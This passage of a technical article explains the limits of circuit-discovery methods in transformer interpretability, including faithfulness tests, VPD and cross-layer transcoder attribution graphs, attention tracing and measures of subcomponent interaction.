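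Similar problems arise in circuits made of attention heads and other standard parts. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) attributes faithfulness scores above 1 to the mix of heads that help with a task and heads that hinder it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that keeping only the highest-scoring connections would improve a circuit's performance but discard connections with important negative effects. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that the MIB benchmark's performance metric rewards a circuit for outperforming the intact model.

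*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had already shown how easily a test can miss such gaps. It proposed deleting the same set of parts *K* from both the circuit *C* and the model *M*, then comparing their performance *F*:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

A complete circuit should keep this difference small for every choice of *K*. The paper tested a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to work out who receives something in a sentence. The circuit looked complete under two ways of sampling *K*, but a greedy search found a *K* for which the difference was 87 percent of the model's original performance score. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have this flaw, because most methods for finding circuits don't search for harmful deletions. Their own graphs cover only a few prompts on one small model, but the 2022 result supports their suspicion.

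### Closing a bracket

The second case study uses the prompt "< u , v >", where the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Pruning without harmful masks left 14 subcomponents, and pruning with them left 158. The penalties on importance differed only by a factor of two, so this comparison is fairer than the one for the princess prompt. The graph with 14 subcomponents again failed completely under harmful masks.

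Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the effect of a simple deletion in the large graph with its effect in the original model. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at "v" from the original model reduced the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the graph reduced it to 0.021 under harmful masks, but left it at about 1.000 when each subcomponent was scaled by its importance. This mismatch with the original model is stronger evidence than a collapse under harmful masks alone, because it does not depend on an unusual combination of partial deletions.

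### Gaps inside and outside the graph

VPD's graphs have no node for Δ or for the subcomponents that pruning removes. Their importance is zero, so the edge formula would give them no influence anyway. A node's incoming edges therefore may not account for all of its activation, and the graph doesn't show the gap. The six-part princess graph, for example, shows two clear routes to the answer, and researchers can tell that something is missing only by testing it.

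Adding a remainder node could fix part of this. When a subcomponent reads from the residual stream, its input is the sum of earlier contributions, apart from the normalization step, so the node could show the total contributed by Δ and the removed subcomponents on a given prompt.

In a CLT graph, error nodes mark where features fail to account for the MLP outputs, and pruning adds to this gap. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80 percent of the total influence on the output. They then prune the edges in the same way, keeping about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges, and loses about 20 percent of the explained behavior.

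Removing a node lowers the completeness score more as the graph shrinks. In the earlier acronym example, removing the first 99 of the 236 nodes lowered the score by 0.04, while the final cut, from 55 nodes to 27, lowered it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node.

These scores come from adding up influence along the graph's edges, so they don't measure what would happen if omitted features changed in strength. Ameisen and colleagues present their findings in simplified diagrams, which they deliberately do not score. These diagrams leave out still more, including "boring" but necessary features, such as those that recognize a math problem.

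CLT graphs can also miss suppression, because by default they show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would omit the suppressed features, although their inactivity helps explain why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without that comparison, they would have to search tens of millions of inactive features.

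### Why a token attends to another

The larger gap in CLT graphs comes from frozen attention patterns, a limitation that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also notes. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer to the letter "B" in the prompt but does not show how the model chose that option.

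Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. They described the activations at both tokens with SAEs and multiplied out the score:

$$\text{score} = \Big(\sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon\Big)_{\text{query}}^{\top} W_{QK}\, \Big(\sum_j f_j v_j + b + \epsilon\Big)_{\text{key}}$$

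The matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to one attention head. As in VPD's version of this sum, each term pairs something on the query side with something on the key side, and the sum gives the exact score only if it includes the leftover terms, which here are the terms containing the errors ε.

For the multiple-choice question, the heads that carried "B" responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads responded to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed those features from the key side in about 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, it stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

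The method also has to identify which attention heads carry each edge. The number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so the method uses an SAE at every layer and draws edges only between neighboring layers. As a result, influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, and its measured value may hold only near the prompt under study. The method does not explain why a head preferred one token over the others, which depends on competition among all the tokens' attention scores. On the multiple-choice question, error nodes also hid how the "correct answer" features arose.

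*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changed the attention layers themselves by training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. Across ten graphs, accounting for 90 percent of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. This makes the circuits easier to read, but they describe the retrained model rather than the original GPT-2.

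*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced attention layers with sparse units and recovered a copying circuit in a two-layer model, which was too limited to show much else. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers circuit graphs built this way for the larger Qwen3-1.7B, including the feature pairs that direct each attention unit. But replacing attention can add its own errors. When Kamath and colleagues tried a different replacement, error nodes came to dominate their graphs.

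VPD does not need a separate method here, because query and key subcomponents are already nodes. In the bracket graph, the second layer's attention brings information about "<" to the position of "v". That information helps activate third-layer query subcomponents that direct attention to an opening bracket. The graph therefore shows one attention layer influencing where another attends.

The strengths of such edges can still be misleading, because attention is nonlinear and VPD estimates its effects from gradients. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0. The first token gets 99.995 percent of the attention, so a small change in its score barely matters, and multiplying the gradient by 10 gives an estimated effect of about 0.0005. Removing whatever produced the score of 10 would lower the first token's share to one half, a change of about 0.5. Bushnaq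 and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

### Influence without the function

Even accurate edges would leave out the functions that connect the nodes, so Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not yet explained the network's computation.

For example, suppose a neuron receives *p* = 2 and *q* = 2 and computes ReLU(*p* + *q* − 3), which gives 1. The gradient is 1 for each input, so each has an edge of 2. Removing either input lowers the output to 0. A unit that computed *p* + *q* − 3 without the ReLU would have the same output and edges, but removing either input would lower its output to −1. The edges alone are not enough to distinguish the two units, even when every weight belongs to a component.

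A CLT avoids part of this problem because each feature adds up its inputs and applies a known threshold. A full CLT graph therefore specifies how to compute its nodes when the errors and attention patterns are held constant. But the function it specifies is the transcoder's. VPD keeps the model's own neurons, though it does not yet provide a simple description of what they do.

The difficulty is greatest where neurons or attention heads lie between subcomponents. In the four-layer model, a subcomponent of an MLP's second matrix reads from 3,072 neurons, and each neuron may combine the effects of every subcomponent in the first matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect simpler behavior. If a network stores the Eiffel Tower's location and a method for counting months in the same MLP, interactions between the two could produce wrong answers, so training should discourage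 them.

They also made a rough measurement of how much the first-matrix subcomponents interact. For each pair, they multiplied a measure of how often both are strongly active on the same token by the overlap in the neurons they write to:

$$\text{weight overlap}(c,c') = \frac{\sum_i |U_{i,c}|\,|U_{i,c'}|}{\sum_i |U_{i,c}|^2}$$

If *c* writes to three neurons with strengths (2, 1, 0) and *c′* with strengths (1, 0, 3), the overlap is 2/5 = 0.4 relative to *c* and 2/10 = 0.2 relative to *c′*. The measure is asymmetric because a strong subcomponent can change how a neuron responds to a weak one even when the weak one doesn't change how the neuron responds to the strong one. Every subcomponent has an overlap of 1 with itself.

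In the first layer, most pairs of subcomponents scored far below 1. Many of the high-scoring pairs had been placed in the same component by VPD's optional clustering step, or included one of a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. Researchers might therefore be able to study much of an MLP as small groups of subcomponents. The second layer had many more interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues think may mean that its decomposition is faulty.

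They call the measure crude and the investigation very preliminary. The measure ignores an interaction's effect on the model's output, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the interaction is harmless. Many weak interactions could also add up. If a subcomponent scores 0.01 with each of 1,000 others, those scores total 10, compared with its score of 1 with itself. A high score shows only that two subcomponents act on the same neurons, not what those neurons compute from them.
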